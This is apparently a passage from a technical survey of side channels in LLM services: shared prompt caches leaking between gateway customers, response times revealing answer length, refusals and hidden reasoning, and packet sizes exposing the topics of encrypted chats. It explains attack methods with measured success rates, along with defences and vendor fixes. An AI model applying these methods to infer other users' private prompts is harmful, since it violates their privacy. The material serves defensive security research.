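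Fahey tested only one model at each provider. He contacted OpenRouter in November 2025 and sent it a draft of the paper in December. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked for access to his code but did not respond after he sent an invitation.

Sun and colleagues found that OpenRouter accounts were still sharing caches in the summer of 2026. They selected 28 of the models used most on OpenRouter in the last week of July, and tested 24 of them by checking the counts of cached tokens. For 12 models, which accounted for about a third of the traffic among the 28, one account could read entries that another had created. One model showed no sharing on the route they tested, and 11 gave inconclusive results. Because they used only one pair of accounts, they could not estimate what proportion of customers or requests the problem affected.

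The study also examined five open-source programs that companies use to run their own gateways. None gave each customer a separate provider account by default. When two customers shared one account, all five programs exposed one customer's cached prompts to the other, at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Gateways cannot easily fix this by opening more accounts. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI separates caches by organisation, and its customers cannot create additional organisations themselves. Anthropic separates them by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation, and allows 100 workspaces per organisation. A gateway with one Anthropic organisation and 101 customers must therefore put at least two of them in the same cache.

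Sun and colleagues also recovered unknown text through one commercial gateway, from an account they controlled. The text was eight words long, with four known candidates for each word (65,536 possibilities), and they got all eight words right. However, they found no stable setting in which they could recover arbitrary text, and they had to stop two attempts with eight candidates per word because the gateway behaved too inconsistently.

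### Separate caches and what they cost

Giving each user a separate cache, as Gu and colleagues recommend, removes the leak between users because no request can hit an entry that another user created. A cache for each organisation protects less, since an employee could learn something about the chief executive's prompts, though the organisation controls who its members are.

Giving each customer a separate cache repeats more computation when customers' prompts have more text in common. Gu and colleagues expected this extra computation to be small because unrelated users seldom send prompts with long identical openings. Such openings have become more common with the spread of coding agents, programs that write and run code for a user, because each agent sends the same long instructions and tool descriptions for every customer. Sun and colleagues examined 17 of these openings from Claude Code,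 Cursor and OpenCode, and all were longer than 1,024 tokens.

To estimate the cost, they replayed 5,713 requests from real conversations after five of these openings. They assumed that reading a token from the cache costs a tenth of the normal price and writing one costs 1.25 times as much as normal. An opening of 5,000 tokens therefore costs as much as 500 ordinary tokens if it is already in the cache and 6,250 if it isn't. With full separation, every customer pays the higher price at least once, and again whenever their copy expires. Full separation cost between 2.29 and 3.14 times as much as sharing everything.

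A server can use a cache salt to separate customers within one cache. In vLLM, the label of each block is a hash of its tokens and the previous block's label. The salt is an extra value hashed into the first label. Every later label depends on the first, so customers who send the same text with different salts get different labels and never hit each other's entries. Customers with the same salt still share entries. Sun and Xiao report that the documentation of both vLLM and Fireworks now gives timing attacks as a reason for keeping caches apart.

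A gateway could use salts to separate its customers, but only if the provider accepts them. None of the providers that Sun and colleagues tested offered a salt with a security guarantee. OpenAI lets customers send a cache key, which affects where OpenAI looks for stored work. When one gateway derived a different key for each of its customers, sharing stopped in all three trials. But OpenAI describes the key as a way to distribute requests, not as a security boundary, so it could change how the key works without warning.

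Salting only the private part of a prompt adds much less overhead than salting all of it. The server shares the public opening among all customers and applies the salt from the first private token onwards. In the replay by Sun and colleagues, this added 1.7 to 2.5 percent overhead compared with sharing everything, and no private tokens became readable by other customers. The operator has to label text correctly. For example, a system prompt that includes a customer's name is not public. The switch from public to private text also has to fall on a block boundary so that no block mixes the two.

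Another proposal, SafeKV, uses rules and a language model to identify sensitive text and shares only the rest, so any private text it misses is exposed. Song and colleagues considered letting customers share only runs of several tokens at a time. In a simulation, raising the minimum from one token to four cut the proportion of text an attacker recovered from 91.5 to 49 percent and roughly doubled the number of queries. This makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

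Pennas and Guarnieri's CacheSolidarity restricts sharing based on who uses the text rather than its content, so it records which user created each cache entry. Suppose Ana fills in a clinic's standard letter with a patient's name, and Ben then uses the same letter for a different patient. Ben's request reuses the cached opening, but the system marks the last entry the two requests have in common, and only Ana can reuse the entries that follow it on her branch. If a third user guesses the name of Ana's patient, the server recomputes that part of the prompt, and the reply is as slow as for a wrong guess.

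In tests with ten users and models of up to 13 billion parameters, CacheSolidarity reused up to 70 percent more cached work than separate caches for each user, and responses began up to 30 percent sooner. It was roughly 5 to 10 percent slower than a server with no protection. When users had no text in common, it made almost no difference. An optional component switches the protection off when the server is so busy that cache hits and misses take about the same time.

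Pennas and Guarnieri acknowledge two cases where the system does not protect users. The first is when the secret is at the very start of the prompt, where there is no earlier entry to mark. They consider this a small risk because a match on a single entry saves little time. The second is when an attacker guesses correctly on the first attempt, before anyone else has reused the opening. If the secret is whether a test was positive or negative, a first guess has an even chance of being right.

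Sun and Xiao tested the second case on their own server. They report results as an advantage, which is the chance that a test answers "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the chance that it does so when the text isn't. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect test scores 1. On the first attempt against CacheSolidarity, their test scored about 0.98. The marks also leaked because they changed how much of a later prompt the server could reuse, and a test that read the marks scored 0.97 to 0.98.

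Sun and Xiao are also sceptical of defences that keep a shared cache and hide the hits. Gu and colleagues had suggested delaying hits until they look like misses, which would still save the provider some computation. But the time saved lets queued requests finish sooner, so another customer can notice the hit without timing the request that caused it. Other researchers are still proposing defences. Yan and Zhang designed Mirage to withstand an attacker who times the whole streamed reply, not only its first token. *Isonomy*, from November 2026, is meant to isolate every request while keeping nearly all the throughput of a fully shared cache.

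Sun and Xiao prove a limit on how much such schemes can benefit customers. If customers within ordinary rate limits can learn nothing about other people's cached text, that text cannot make their replies faster, because a faster reply itself reveals information. The provider can still save computing power, but passing any speed-up on to customers leaks some information. Sun and Xiao therefore recommend a separate salt for each group of people who trust one another, chosen by whoever knows where the boundaries lie, such as the gateway or the company that built the application. They say a provider that still wants to share across those boundaries should make sharing optional and disclose the privacy risk.

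## What total response time reveals about answers and hidden reasoning

A provider can turn off speculative decoding and shared prompt caches, but an ordinary language model always writes one token after another, so a longer answer takes longer to finish. Anyone who can time a whole reply can therefore estimate its length, even if the service sends it in one piece.

### From seconds to tokens

An observer who knows the usual time to first token (TTFT) and the usual gap between tokens, *g*, can turn the total time *T* into an estimate of the number of tokens, *N*:

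$$N \approx 1 + \frac{T - \text{TTFT}}{g}$$

If the first token takes 0.5 seconds and each later token takes 20 milliseconds, a 30-token refusal takes 0.5 + 29 × 0.02 = 1.08 seconds and a 600-token answer takes 12.48 seconds. An observer can tell these two replies apart without knowing much about the server.

Finer distinctions are harder. An error of 0.2 seconds in the time to first token shifts the estimate by 10 tokens, whatever the length of the reply. An error in the time per token matters more for long replies. If the server is busy and each token takes 40 milliseconds, a 300-token answer also takes about 12.5 seconds, and the observer would estimate twice its actual length.

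The length of an answer matters to an observer only if it varies with something private. For example, a service that refuses in one sentence and answers in several paragraphs reveals which requests it refused.

### Languages and labels

Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, looked for private facts that change the number of tokens in a reply. Their attacker is a passive observer who knows the application's task, such as translation, and can also use the application as an ordinary customer. The observer records the sizes of the encrypted request and reply and the time between them.

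They first tried to infer the language someone was translating into. Language models split some languages into more tokens than others, because their vocabularies contain more long pieces of the languages that dominate the training data. If two 300-byte replies take 1.5 and 3 seconds to generate at 20 milliseconds a token, the first has about 75 tokens of 4 bytes each and the second has about 150 tokens of 2 bytes each. The number of bytes per token differs between languages, and so does the ratio of the reply's size to the request's size, since the same sentence takes more bytes in some languages than in others.

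The researchers measured both figures for 1,000 translations into each candidate language, then tried to identify a user's language from 50 requests. With exact token counts, they were right 82.5 percent of the time on average for Tower, a translation model based on Llama 2, compared with about 10 percent for random guessing. With only one request, accuracy was 48 percent. Bytes per token or the size ratio alone gave about 70 percent, so message sizes revealed a lot without any timing.

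The researchers could identify a translation's language almost as accurately from response times as from exact token counts. With the client in Ohio and the model on a rented server in Oregon, they estimated token counts from response times and identified the language with 83.2 percent accuracy for Tower, and 75.8 and 81.3 percent for two other translation models. They always recognised Tower's translations into Chinese, Russian and Korean, but recognised Spanish only about half the time because they confused it with related languages.

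The second target was an application that sorts texts into two classes and explains each decision. A model may tend to write longer explanations for one class. Zhang and colleagues tested 12 such tasks on Gemma2-9B, an open model from Google. When the prompt contained example explanations of equal length for both classes, an observer with exact token counts could identify the class 63 to 67 percent of the time, against 50 percent for random guessing. When the examples exaggerated the model's tendency, accuracy rose by about 15 points on average. When they went against it, accuracy fell to 55 percent. On one task, the explanations were about equally long for both classes, and the observer did no better than chance.

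Those experiments made the observer's task easier, because each server handled one request at a time. On the researchers' own machine, the correlation between response time and token count was at least 0.987 for every model. For GPT-4o, accessed through OpenAI's commercial service, it was only 0.370. The time per token varied more than twofold, probably because of other customers' requests, while network delay varied by about 30 percent.

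To compensate, the researchers sent GPT-4o their own requests every minute from the same city as the user, and used the median of the last five measurements to estimate the current delay and pace. They could then identify the class 74.7 percent of the time, compared with 86.9 percent from exact token counts. Both figures come from prompts whose examples exaggerated the difference in length, so they are weak evidence about applications without that bias.

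Telling the model to write a 60-word explanation helped on GPT-4o, where the attack's accuracy from exact token counts fell from 88.2 to 61.9 percent on three especially leaky tasks. It did not help on Gemma2-9B. For translation, the researchers considered delaying every reply until it took as long as one in the slowest language. This would nearly double Tower's average response time, because Korean needs about twice as many tokens as the other languages. It would add only about 13 percent for the other two models, whose vocabularies encode languages more evenly.

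### Refusals observed from another GPU

An attacker can also estimate an answer's length without seeing any network traffic. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026; not the Song who led the prompt-cache experiments) studied servers whose graphics processors (GPUs) are rented to different customers. The attacker runs an ordinary program on one GPU while a victim's language model runs on another.

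The two GPUs have separate memory but share the server's main memory. The attacker's program repeatedly reads its own data from main memory and times each read. When the victim's GPU writes a lot of data to main memory, the attacker's reads slow down by a few nanoseconds. The slowdown lasts about as long as the victim's model is generating text, so its duration indicates the length of the answer.

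This works only if the victim's GPU keeps writing to main memory throughout the answer. In the successful attacks, the operator had stored part of the model in main memory instead of on the GPU (offloading). The researchers also tested four configurations of a standard serving setup, which keeps the model on the GPU and moves only its cache to main memory in short bursts. There, they could not even detect whether the model was active.

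For output length, the reported Spearman correlations are 0.95 to 0.998 across five models from three families. A Spearman correlation measures how closely the order of two lists matches. If answers of 20, 100 and 400 tokens produced slowdowns of 1, 2 and 3 seconds, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though the times are not proportional to the lengths. A correlation of 0.99 therefore does not mean the attacker recovered 99 percent of the lengths exactly.

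Those scores also come from favourable conditions. The researchers set the length of each answer and counted only the runs in which the attack could separate one request from the next. It did so in six of nine runs on the three larger models, and failed when requests overlapped or came a second or less apart. When the researchers let the model end its own answers, up to a limit of 256 tokens, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. The attack also needs other activity in main memory to make the slowdown detectable, though the attacker can generate this.

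The researchers then used the duration to predict whether the model had refused a request. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on refusals and on ordinary answers, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Result of refusal inference |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Balanced accuracy of 0.955 on 44 prompts |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 and 0.82 in two runs; the third run failed |
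| Llama-3.1-8B | No better than chance in one run; the other two failed |
| Mistral-7B | No difference in duration to detect |

Mistral-7B refused only 2 of 22 prompts that it should have refused, and answered the others at full length. A model that refused with a detailed explanation or a list of alternatives would presumably defeat the attack in the same way. The attack also failed on Llama because it could not reliably separate the requests, even though Llama's refusals were 90 to 120 seconds shorter than its answers.

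Even the best result could mislead an attacker if refusals are rare. Suppose a model refuses 100 of 10,000 requests, and the attack is right 95.5 percent of the time on both refusals and answers. It would correctly flag about 96 refusals and wrongly flag about 446 ordinary answers, so fewer than one flag in five would be correct. A refusal also doesn't prove that the request was harmful, because models sometimes refuse harmless requests.

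Putting the two customers' GPUs on separate memory controllers, the circuits that manage access to main memory, nearly eliminated the signal. A test workload slowed the attacker's reads by 336 nanoseconds when the GPUs shared a controller and by 0.3 nanoseconds when they did not.

### Hidden reasoning

Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and providers often hide most or all of that text. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. At 20 milliseconds a token, 300 hidden tokens take 6 seconds and 30,000 take 10 minutes. An observer might hope to learn from this delay whether the model reasoned, how much, or even what the reasoning contained.

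There is good evidence that a delay can reveal whether a model reasoned. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026), a study of whether models change their answers when a user objects, also recorded the wait for the first token. In one scenario, GPT-5's median wait was 0.9 seconds at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.3 seconds at the highest. The median for GPT-4.1, which has no such setting, was 0.4 seconds. A customer who waits 20 seconds for GPT-5's first token can be fairly sure that the model reasoned first.

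The inference is weaker for other services. *FinRetrieval* (2026) tested AI agents that looked up financial data. Turning on reasoning increased OpenAI's median response time from 9.9 to 31.2 seconds, but Claude's and Google's times increased by only about a fifth. With reasoning on, all took 25 to 45 seconds, although without it some had taken four times as long as others. An observer who doesn't know which model is running can't tell whether a slow response involved reasoning.

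A short wait doesn't prove that a model did no reasoning. *AURAL* (2026) describes a speech model that reasons in internal numerical states instead of writing out its steps. Its reasoning took 0.036 seconds, compared with 1.099 seconds for a version that wrote the steps out. The model began its visible answer after about a tenth of a second, so an observer could easily conclude that it hadn't reasoned at all.

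An observer can estimate how many tokens a model spent on reasoning, like the length of an answer, by multiplying the wait by the model's output speed. Until November 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis did the reverse, calculating how long customers waited for an answer from the average number of reasoning tokens and the output speed. It now measures the wait on each request, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. The estimate depends on knowing the model and its current speed, and OpenAI warns in its *model release notes* that thinking time "is not directly comparable across different models."

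Customers can often see how much a model reasoned. OpenAI, for example, reports the exact number of reasoning tokens with each reply to developers who use its API, because it charges for them. An eavesdropper doesn't see that number, so they would learn something new by estimating it from the response time.

Some researchers have asked whether customers can trust the reported number of hidden tokens, since a provider could charge for reasoning that never happened. In *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to predict that number from the prompt and the answer. In one test, 63.81 percent of its predictions were within 33 percent of the true count.

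*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the provider commit to numerical fingerprints of the hidden tokens, arranged in a hash tree so that it cannot change them later. An auditor then checks a sample and tests whether the reasoning is related to the answer. This method detected up to 94.7 percent of inflated token counts.

*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a dishonest provider can defeat both audits. By submitting the genuine reasoning several times, a provider could inflate the count by an average of 1,469 percent without CoIn detecting it, turning a $100 bill into about $1,569. By supplying doctored training data, a provider could inflate the count by 247 percent under the prediction method. The researchers blame the audits' reliance on evidence that the provider supplies.

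None of these three papers uses elapsed time, though it might expose the most blatant overbilling. If a model generates 500 hidden tokens in 10 seconds, a bill inflated by 1,469 percent would list 7,845 tokens, which should take about 157 seconds at the same speed. A provider that replied after 10 seconds would appear to be running its model nearly 16 times as fast as it really was. However, customers seldom know the true speed, and a provider that inflated its counts modestly could delay its replies to match.

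No published work seems to have recovered the content of hidden reasoning from response time. A single duration generally carries too little information for that. An observer who could distinguish 1,024 durations would learn at most 10 bits from each one, far less than a 2,000-token reasoning text contains. An observer might still be able to tell a few known possibilities apart if they led to reasoning of different lengths, as with the class labels in *Time Will Tell*, but nobody seems to have tested this on hidden reasoning.

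An eavesdropper may also be unable to tell when the reasoning ends. *SkillWatermark* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on leaks from AI agents, states that traffic patterns alone do not let an observer separate the reasoning phase from the answer, though it did not test this directly. The claim is plausible for services that send progress messages or summaries while the model reasons, since no silent gap then marks the reasoning phase. If it is correct, the total time would give only the combined length of the reasoning and the answer.

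### The size of the model

Response time can also reveal facts about the model itself, which are the same for every customer and question. Many companies do not publish how many parameters their models have. Parameters are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate a model's parameter count and its depth, or number of layers.

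Their method uses the time to first token, not the total time. The time to first token grows with the length of the prompt, the number of layers and the width of the model (the number of values that represent each token inside it). A deep, narrow model and a shallow, wide one may take equally long, so the researchers needed an estimate of the width before they could use the timings.

The model's width came from a different leak. Some services report the probability of each token they generate, and collecting these probabilities for many prompts reveals the approximate width. On 32 open models, the width estimate was off by 23 percent on average. Combining this estimate with timing gave the depth and the number of parameters to within about 53 percent on average for models with at least 3 billion parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, an error of that size would mean an estimate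 of 47 billion or 153 billion.

The timing measurements required about 10 million tokens, but the whole procedure required more than 200 billion for models with billions of parameters, nearly all of them to estimate the width. This method needs the probabilities that a service reports, so it would not work if the service stopped reporting them, although the timing would still vary with the model's size.

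Such an estimate may interest a competitor, or a customer who suspects that a provider has substituted a smaller model, but it reveals nothing about what other customers asked. Hiding it would also require different measures from hiding the length of an answer, because giving every reply the same number of tokens would leave the time to first token unchanged.

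## Packet sizes and timing in encrypted AI conversations

Someone who records a streamed answer gets the size and arrival time of each packet, which amounts to hundreds of numbers instead of a single total time. Network researchers were drawing inferences from recordings like these long before chatbots existed, and their work is a closer precedent than the attacks on RSA and AES. Kocher's attacker could test whether a recovered key was right, but an eavesdropper who analyses traffic usually gets only a guess at what somebody typed, said or read, and often cannot check it.

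### Keystrokes, phone calls and websites

Administrators use the SSH protocol to control remote computers over an encrypted connection. Song, Wagner and Tian pointed out in *Timing Analysis of Keystrokes and Timing Attacks on SSH* (2001) that in interactive use, SSH sent each keystroke in its own packet as soon as the user pressed the key. The gaps between packets therefore matched the gaps between keystrokes, which depend partly on which keys the user presses. Packet sizes also leaked a little information, because SSH with a block cipher padded packets only to the next multiple of eight bytes.

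Song and colleagues built a system called Herbivore that used these timings to guess passwords typed during a session, and they report that it made an exhaustive search 50 times faster. That speedup reduces the search by between five and six bits, so it endangers a weak password much more than a long random one. In a vulnerability note from the same year, *Weaknesses in the SSH protocol simplify brute-force attacks against passwords* (2001), the CERT Coordination Center says the timings allow educated guesses about what the user typed.

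Encrypted internet calls have leaked information through their packet sizes. Some calling software compresses speech at a variable rate, using more bytes for some sounds than for others. If the encryption adds a fixed number of bytes to each packet, the packet sizes still vary with the sounds. In 2008, researchers used this to detect particular phrases in calls they could not decrypt, though their accuracy varied a lot from phrase to phrase.

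Website fingerprinting uses packet sizes and timing together. The observer visits a list of sites, records the traffic each one produces and trains a classifier to recognise each site from its traffic. Pouryousef and colleagues write that this worked even against Tor, a network that relays traffic through several computers to hide which sites people visit. They add that later studies of real traffic cast doubt on whether the laboratory results would hold outside the laboratory.

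Researchers who study chatbots have tried to recover text, as others have with SSH passwords, and to recognise which of a known set of possibilities they are observing, as others have with websites. Recognition has generally been easier.

### What size and timing each reveal

Suppose each packet carries one token and 100 bytes of overhead. Packets of 105, 102 and 107 bytes then hold tokens of 5, 2 and 7 characters, since an English letter takes one byte. Network delays don't change these sizes, but they make the timing harder to interpret. If the third packet arrives 200 milliseconds late, the model may have needed longer for that token, the server may have been busy with other customers, or a router may have been congested.

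A provider can hide packet sizes by adding bytes, which uses more bandwidth but doesn't make users wait. Hiding timing usually requires holding tokens back or sending extra packets.

Packet sizes and timing carry overlapping information. A longer answer produces more packets and takes more time, and a packet that holds several tokens is bigger and often follows a longer gap. Researchers therefore tend to give a classifier both signals and let it use whichever is more informative. This gives a fair idea of how much a service leaks in total, but researchers also need to test each signal alone to show a provider which one to fix.

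### Reconstructing answers from token lengths

In early 2024, many chatbots sent each token as soon as the model produced it, without padding. Each message often repeated the whole answer so far, so the increase in size from one message to the next gave the length of the new token. In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tried to reconstruct the text from these lengths.

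Many sentences fit the same list of lengths. In one of the researchers' examples, almost 800,000 pairs of nouns fit "She has a ___ and a ___" when one noun has four letters and the other has five. To choose among the possibilities, they trained a language model on a large collection of ChatGPT answers to translate lengths into sentences, using each reconstructed sentence as context for the next. The method relied on assistants reusing stock phrases, particularly at the start of an answer.

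Weiss and colleagues reported in a March 2024 preprint that their attack accurately reconstructed 29 percent of answers and inferred the topic of 55 percent. The version published that August gives 27 and 53 percent. Both pairs of figures are often quoted as though they described complete answers, but the published ones, at least, apply only to the first segment, which is roughly the first sentence.

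The researchers scored how closely each reconstruction matched the original's meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. They counted a sentence as reconstructed above 0.9 and its topic as exposed above 0.5. They chose the lower threshold after asking 100 people whether reconstructed sentences captured the content or topic of the originals. The 0.5 threshold is generous. In one success, the original sentence warned that alcohol harms liver function, and the reconstruction warned that it harms sleep. An eavesdropper would have learned that the user asked about alcohol and health, but would have been wrong about the user's concern.

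Of the complete answers, 38 percent passed the lower threshold, about 9 percent passed the higher one, and about 1 percent matched letter for letter. On prompts about subjects missing from the training data, the success rate for first segments fell from 53 to 28 percent. When the researchers trained their model on ordinary web text instead of ChatGPT answers, the rate fell to 5 percent.

They also tested traffic captured from real services. When the services were not grouping tokens, the attack exposed the topic of the first segment in 38 percent of cases on the ChatGPT website and 41 percent on Microsoft's Copilot. On OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs, it succeeded in 17.7 percent of cases.

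Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure and serves AI models, tried the attack itself. *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* reports that the company's engineers reproduced the researchers' examples, but that accuracy "varied immensely" with other answers and other models. It also notes that the attacker cannot check a reconstruction against the original. A fluent sentence about the wrong illness would therefore look as convincing to the attacker as a correct one.

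Weiss and colleagues began notifying the affected companies in early February 2024. They suggested adding random padding, grouping tokens, or sending the whole answer at once. Most of the companies patched their systems within a month, but Perplexity, Writesonic, CKSource and Anthropic did not reply to messages sent over six weeks. Cloudflare added a field called "p" to every streamed message and filled it with a random number of characters. It did the same for customers who used its gateway to reach other companies' models. Cloudflare had seen no malicious use of the leak.

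### Detecting one topic

Random padding makes it much harder to infer the length of each token, but an observer doesn't need every length to recognise a topic. In *Whisper Leak*, Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether a classifier could pick out one topic from the encrypted traffic of 28 commercial models.

The topic was whether money laundering is legal. The researchers used a language model to help write 100 versions of the question and sent each version 100 times to each model. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each. They inserted extra spaces into the questions to keep prompt caching from affecting the timing. They trained the classifiers on 80 versions of the target question and tested them on the other 20.

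A classifier of this kind gives every conversation a score, and the observer flags those above some threshold. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of target conversations that get flagged. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. The researchers summarised this trade-off with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 percent for a perfect classifier. Random guessing would score about 46 percent, because that was the proportion of target conversations in the data.

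The best classifier scored above 97 percent on 17 of the 28 models. The paper's text gives the threshold for these 17 as 98 percent, but only 13 models reach it in the paper's table. The three lowest scores were 71.2 percent for Amazon's Nova Lite, 76.9 percent for a small Phi-3.5 model on Microsoft's service and 77.5 percent for Amazon's Nova Pro. The score for a given model could also vary by host, with GPT-4o mini at 98.6 percent on OpenAI's service and 93.4 percent on Microsoft's.

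The researchers tested packet sizes and timing separately and together. The table gives the scores for six of the models from one of their three classifiers, a neural network that processes the packets in order.

| Model and provider | Sizes only | Timing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 100.0% | 64.3% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.3% | 75.4% | 98.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
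| GPT-4.1 nano (Microsoft) | 82.4% | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.3% | 82.4% | 83.1% |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 74.9% | 57.3% | 77.5% |

In *Whisper Leak*, timing added nothing to packet sizes for the most exposed models. These services sent about one token at a time, so packet sizes directly revealed token lengths. Timing mattered more where sizes were less informative. On Claude 3 Haiku, which sent about six tokens at a time, sizes and timing each scored 80 percent alone and 91 percent together. Most of the leak therefore came from packet sizes, and the paper's highest scores are poor evidence about timing.

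OpenAI was among the companies that patched the token-length leak in 2024, but its fix evidently did not cover all its products. When McDonald and Bar Or later tested its API, it was still sending tokens one at a time in packets whose sizes revealed the tokens' lengths.

The target was also narrower than the word "topic" suggests. The 20 test questions were rewordings of the same question the classifier had trained on, such as "Is it a felony to launder money?" The experiment doesn't show whether the classifier would detect a request for help with a novel about money laundering, or whether it would confuse money laundering with tax evasion. An observer looking for political dissent would have to recognize a much wider range of questions.

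### One conversation in 10,000

Target conversations made up nearly half of the data, whereas in ordinary traffic almost nobody is asking about money laundering. If a share *π* of all conversations are on the target topic, and a detector has recall *r* and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, its precision is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

If half of all conversations are targets, a detector that catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest is correct in 99 percent of its flags. If one in 10,000 is a target, a million conversations include 100 targets. The same detector flags 99 of them, along with 9,999 of the 999,900 others, so just under 1 percent of its flags are correct.

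McDonald and Bar Or allowed for this by projecting their results to a ratio of 10,000 unrelated conversations to one target. They also set the threshold high, so the detector missed most targets but made very few false alarms. For 17 models, *Whisper Leak* reports a projected precision of 100 percent when the detector catches 5 to 20 percent of targets. For eight of these models, projected precision was still 100 percent when the detector caught half of the targets.

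These projections rest on a small number of unrelated conversations. The published figures are consistent with a test set of about 2,343 of them, a fifth of the 11,716 collected. If exactly one triggers a false alarm, *f* is 1/2,343, and with a recall of 50 percent the formula gives a precision of 10.5 percent, which the paper reports for four of the models. A single false alarm can therefore lower the projected precision from 100 percent to about 10 percent.

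A reported precision of 100 percent probably means that the detector made no false alarms in about 2,343 attempts. By the usual statistical rule, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about one in 780. At that rate, a detector that caught half of the targets would be right about 4 percent of the time when it flagged a conversation. For half of its flags to be correct while it caught 20 percent of targets, its false alarm rate would have to be one in 50,000, which is too low to establish from a few thousand conversations. Microsoft's announcement of *Whisper Leak* describes the precision estimates as projections limited by the amount and variety of the data.

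The evidence therefore shows that the detectors were far better than the one in the 99 percent example, since a 1 percent false alarm rate would have produced about 23 errors in that test set. It doesn't show how much better they were, or that they would never raise a false alarm. More data might also help the attacker. When the researchers collected 121,111 conversations with one model, GPT-4o on Microsoft's service, the classifiers kept improving as the training set grew.

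An observer may also see many conversations by the same person. If the detector in the example flagged two conversations by one user, and its mistakes were independent, the chance that the user was interested in the topic would rise from about 1 percent to about 50 percent. But its mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a law student whose ordinary questions resemble the target topic would set off false alarms repeatedly.

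A detector with low precision can still do harm. A government that monitors a million conversations could use one to pick out 10,000 for closer attention, and 99 of every 100 people it then investigated would have asked about something else.

### Padding, batching and extra packets

The researchers tested three defences. They measured random padding on live traffic from Microsoft's service. They simulated the other two by altering recorded traffic, either grouping five tokens per packet or inserting fake packets at random intervals.

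| Defence | Model | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | GPT-4o mini (Microsoft) | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Five tokens per packet | GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Fake packets | GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.1% | 93.3% |

These reductions are modest, but McDonald and Bar Or chose GPT-4o mini for this comparison because the defences worked unusually poorly on it, which they could not explain. For most of the other models they tried, grouping five or more tokens removed most of the risk. However, the attack still scored 99 percent on Alibaba's Qwen models, which already sent about 4.4 tokens at a time.

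Fake packets had equally uneven effects. When the classifier used only sizes, they reduced its score on xAI's Grok 3 mini from 90.0 to 72.1 percent, but its score on Gemini 1.5 Flash rose slightly, from 81.0 to 81.7. Fake packets also typically doubled or tripled the traffic, but users received every real token without delay.

Padding lowered the attack's score only from 97.5 to 92.9 percent, but Microsoft's announcement of *Whisper Leak* describes the padded service as "no longer a practical risk". The rarity of target conversations makes this more plausible. On an earlier set of recordings, GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's service scored 93.4 percent without padding. With 10,000 other conversations for each target, a detector that caught 10 percent of targets had a projected precision of only 2.3 percent for that model, compared with 100 percent for a model that scored 97.1 percent. These projections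 have the same weakness as the others, and the researchers acknowledge that better attacks could change their assessment.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025 and published in November, after some providers had made changes. Except for those with padding, the scores above are for the services before these changes.

OpenAI added a field called "obfuscation" to its streamed messages in August 2025. The field contains random characters meant to even out message sizes as a protection against side channels, according to *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, part of the documentation for one of OpenAI's software libraries. The field is on by default, but developers can turn it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network between their application and OpenAI. The padding covers only that part of the route, so an application that passes the answer on to its own users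 token by token would need to add its own.

Microsoft then added the same kind of field to its Azure service in October. According to Microsoft, Mistral added a similar parameter called "p", and xAI deployed a protection that Microsoft does not describe. Other providers declined to make changes or never replied. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used the attack outside research.

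All the fixes with published details change the size of messages. None evens out the delays between packets, so where timing was the stronger signal, as with GPT-4.1 nano in the first table, much of the leak probably remains. Microsoft advises worried users to choose providers that have added protections, turn off streaming, use a virtual private network (VPN) or avoid sensitive subjects on networks they don't trust. A VPN hides the traffic from the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, but the VPN company can observe it instead.

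### Identifying the model and the kind of request

In September 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues studied how accurately an observer can identify which model is answering, the category of the request, and the task of a group of cooperating AI agents. The abstract reports accuracies of 97.7 percent for the model, 76.7 percent for the category, and up to 90.7 percent for the agents' task. The results in the body of the paper are lower, at 95.7 percent for the model, 65 to 67 percent for the category, and 85 to 86 percent for the task.

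The benchmark's 60,000 interactions are repetitions of the same 60 prompts on models that the researchers ran themselves. The repetitions show how much the traffic varies when the same request produces different answers, but they add no new requests. For the detailed results, the researchers trained the classifier on 48 prompts in each round and tested it on the other 12, so it could not score well by memorising prompts. The figure of 67 percent, against 17 percent for guessing, is therefore a fair measure for new prompts of the same kind.

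Some of that accuracy could have come from the length of the question, since a request to summarise a text includes that text. A classifier that used only the traffic from user to model identified the category 52 percent of the time. The researchers therefore repeated the test with only the traffic from model to user, and accuracy rose slightly, from 65 to 67 percent. In this test, timing alone identified the category 55 percent of the time and packet sizes alone 49 percent, so the advantage of sizes over timing in *Whisper Leak* does not always hold.

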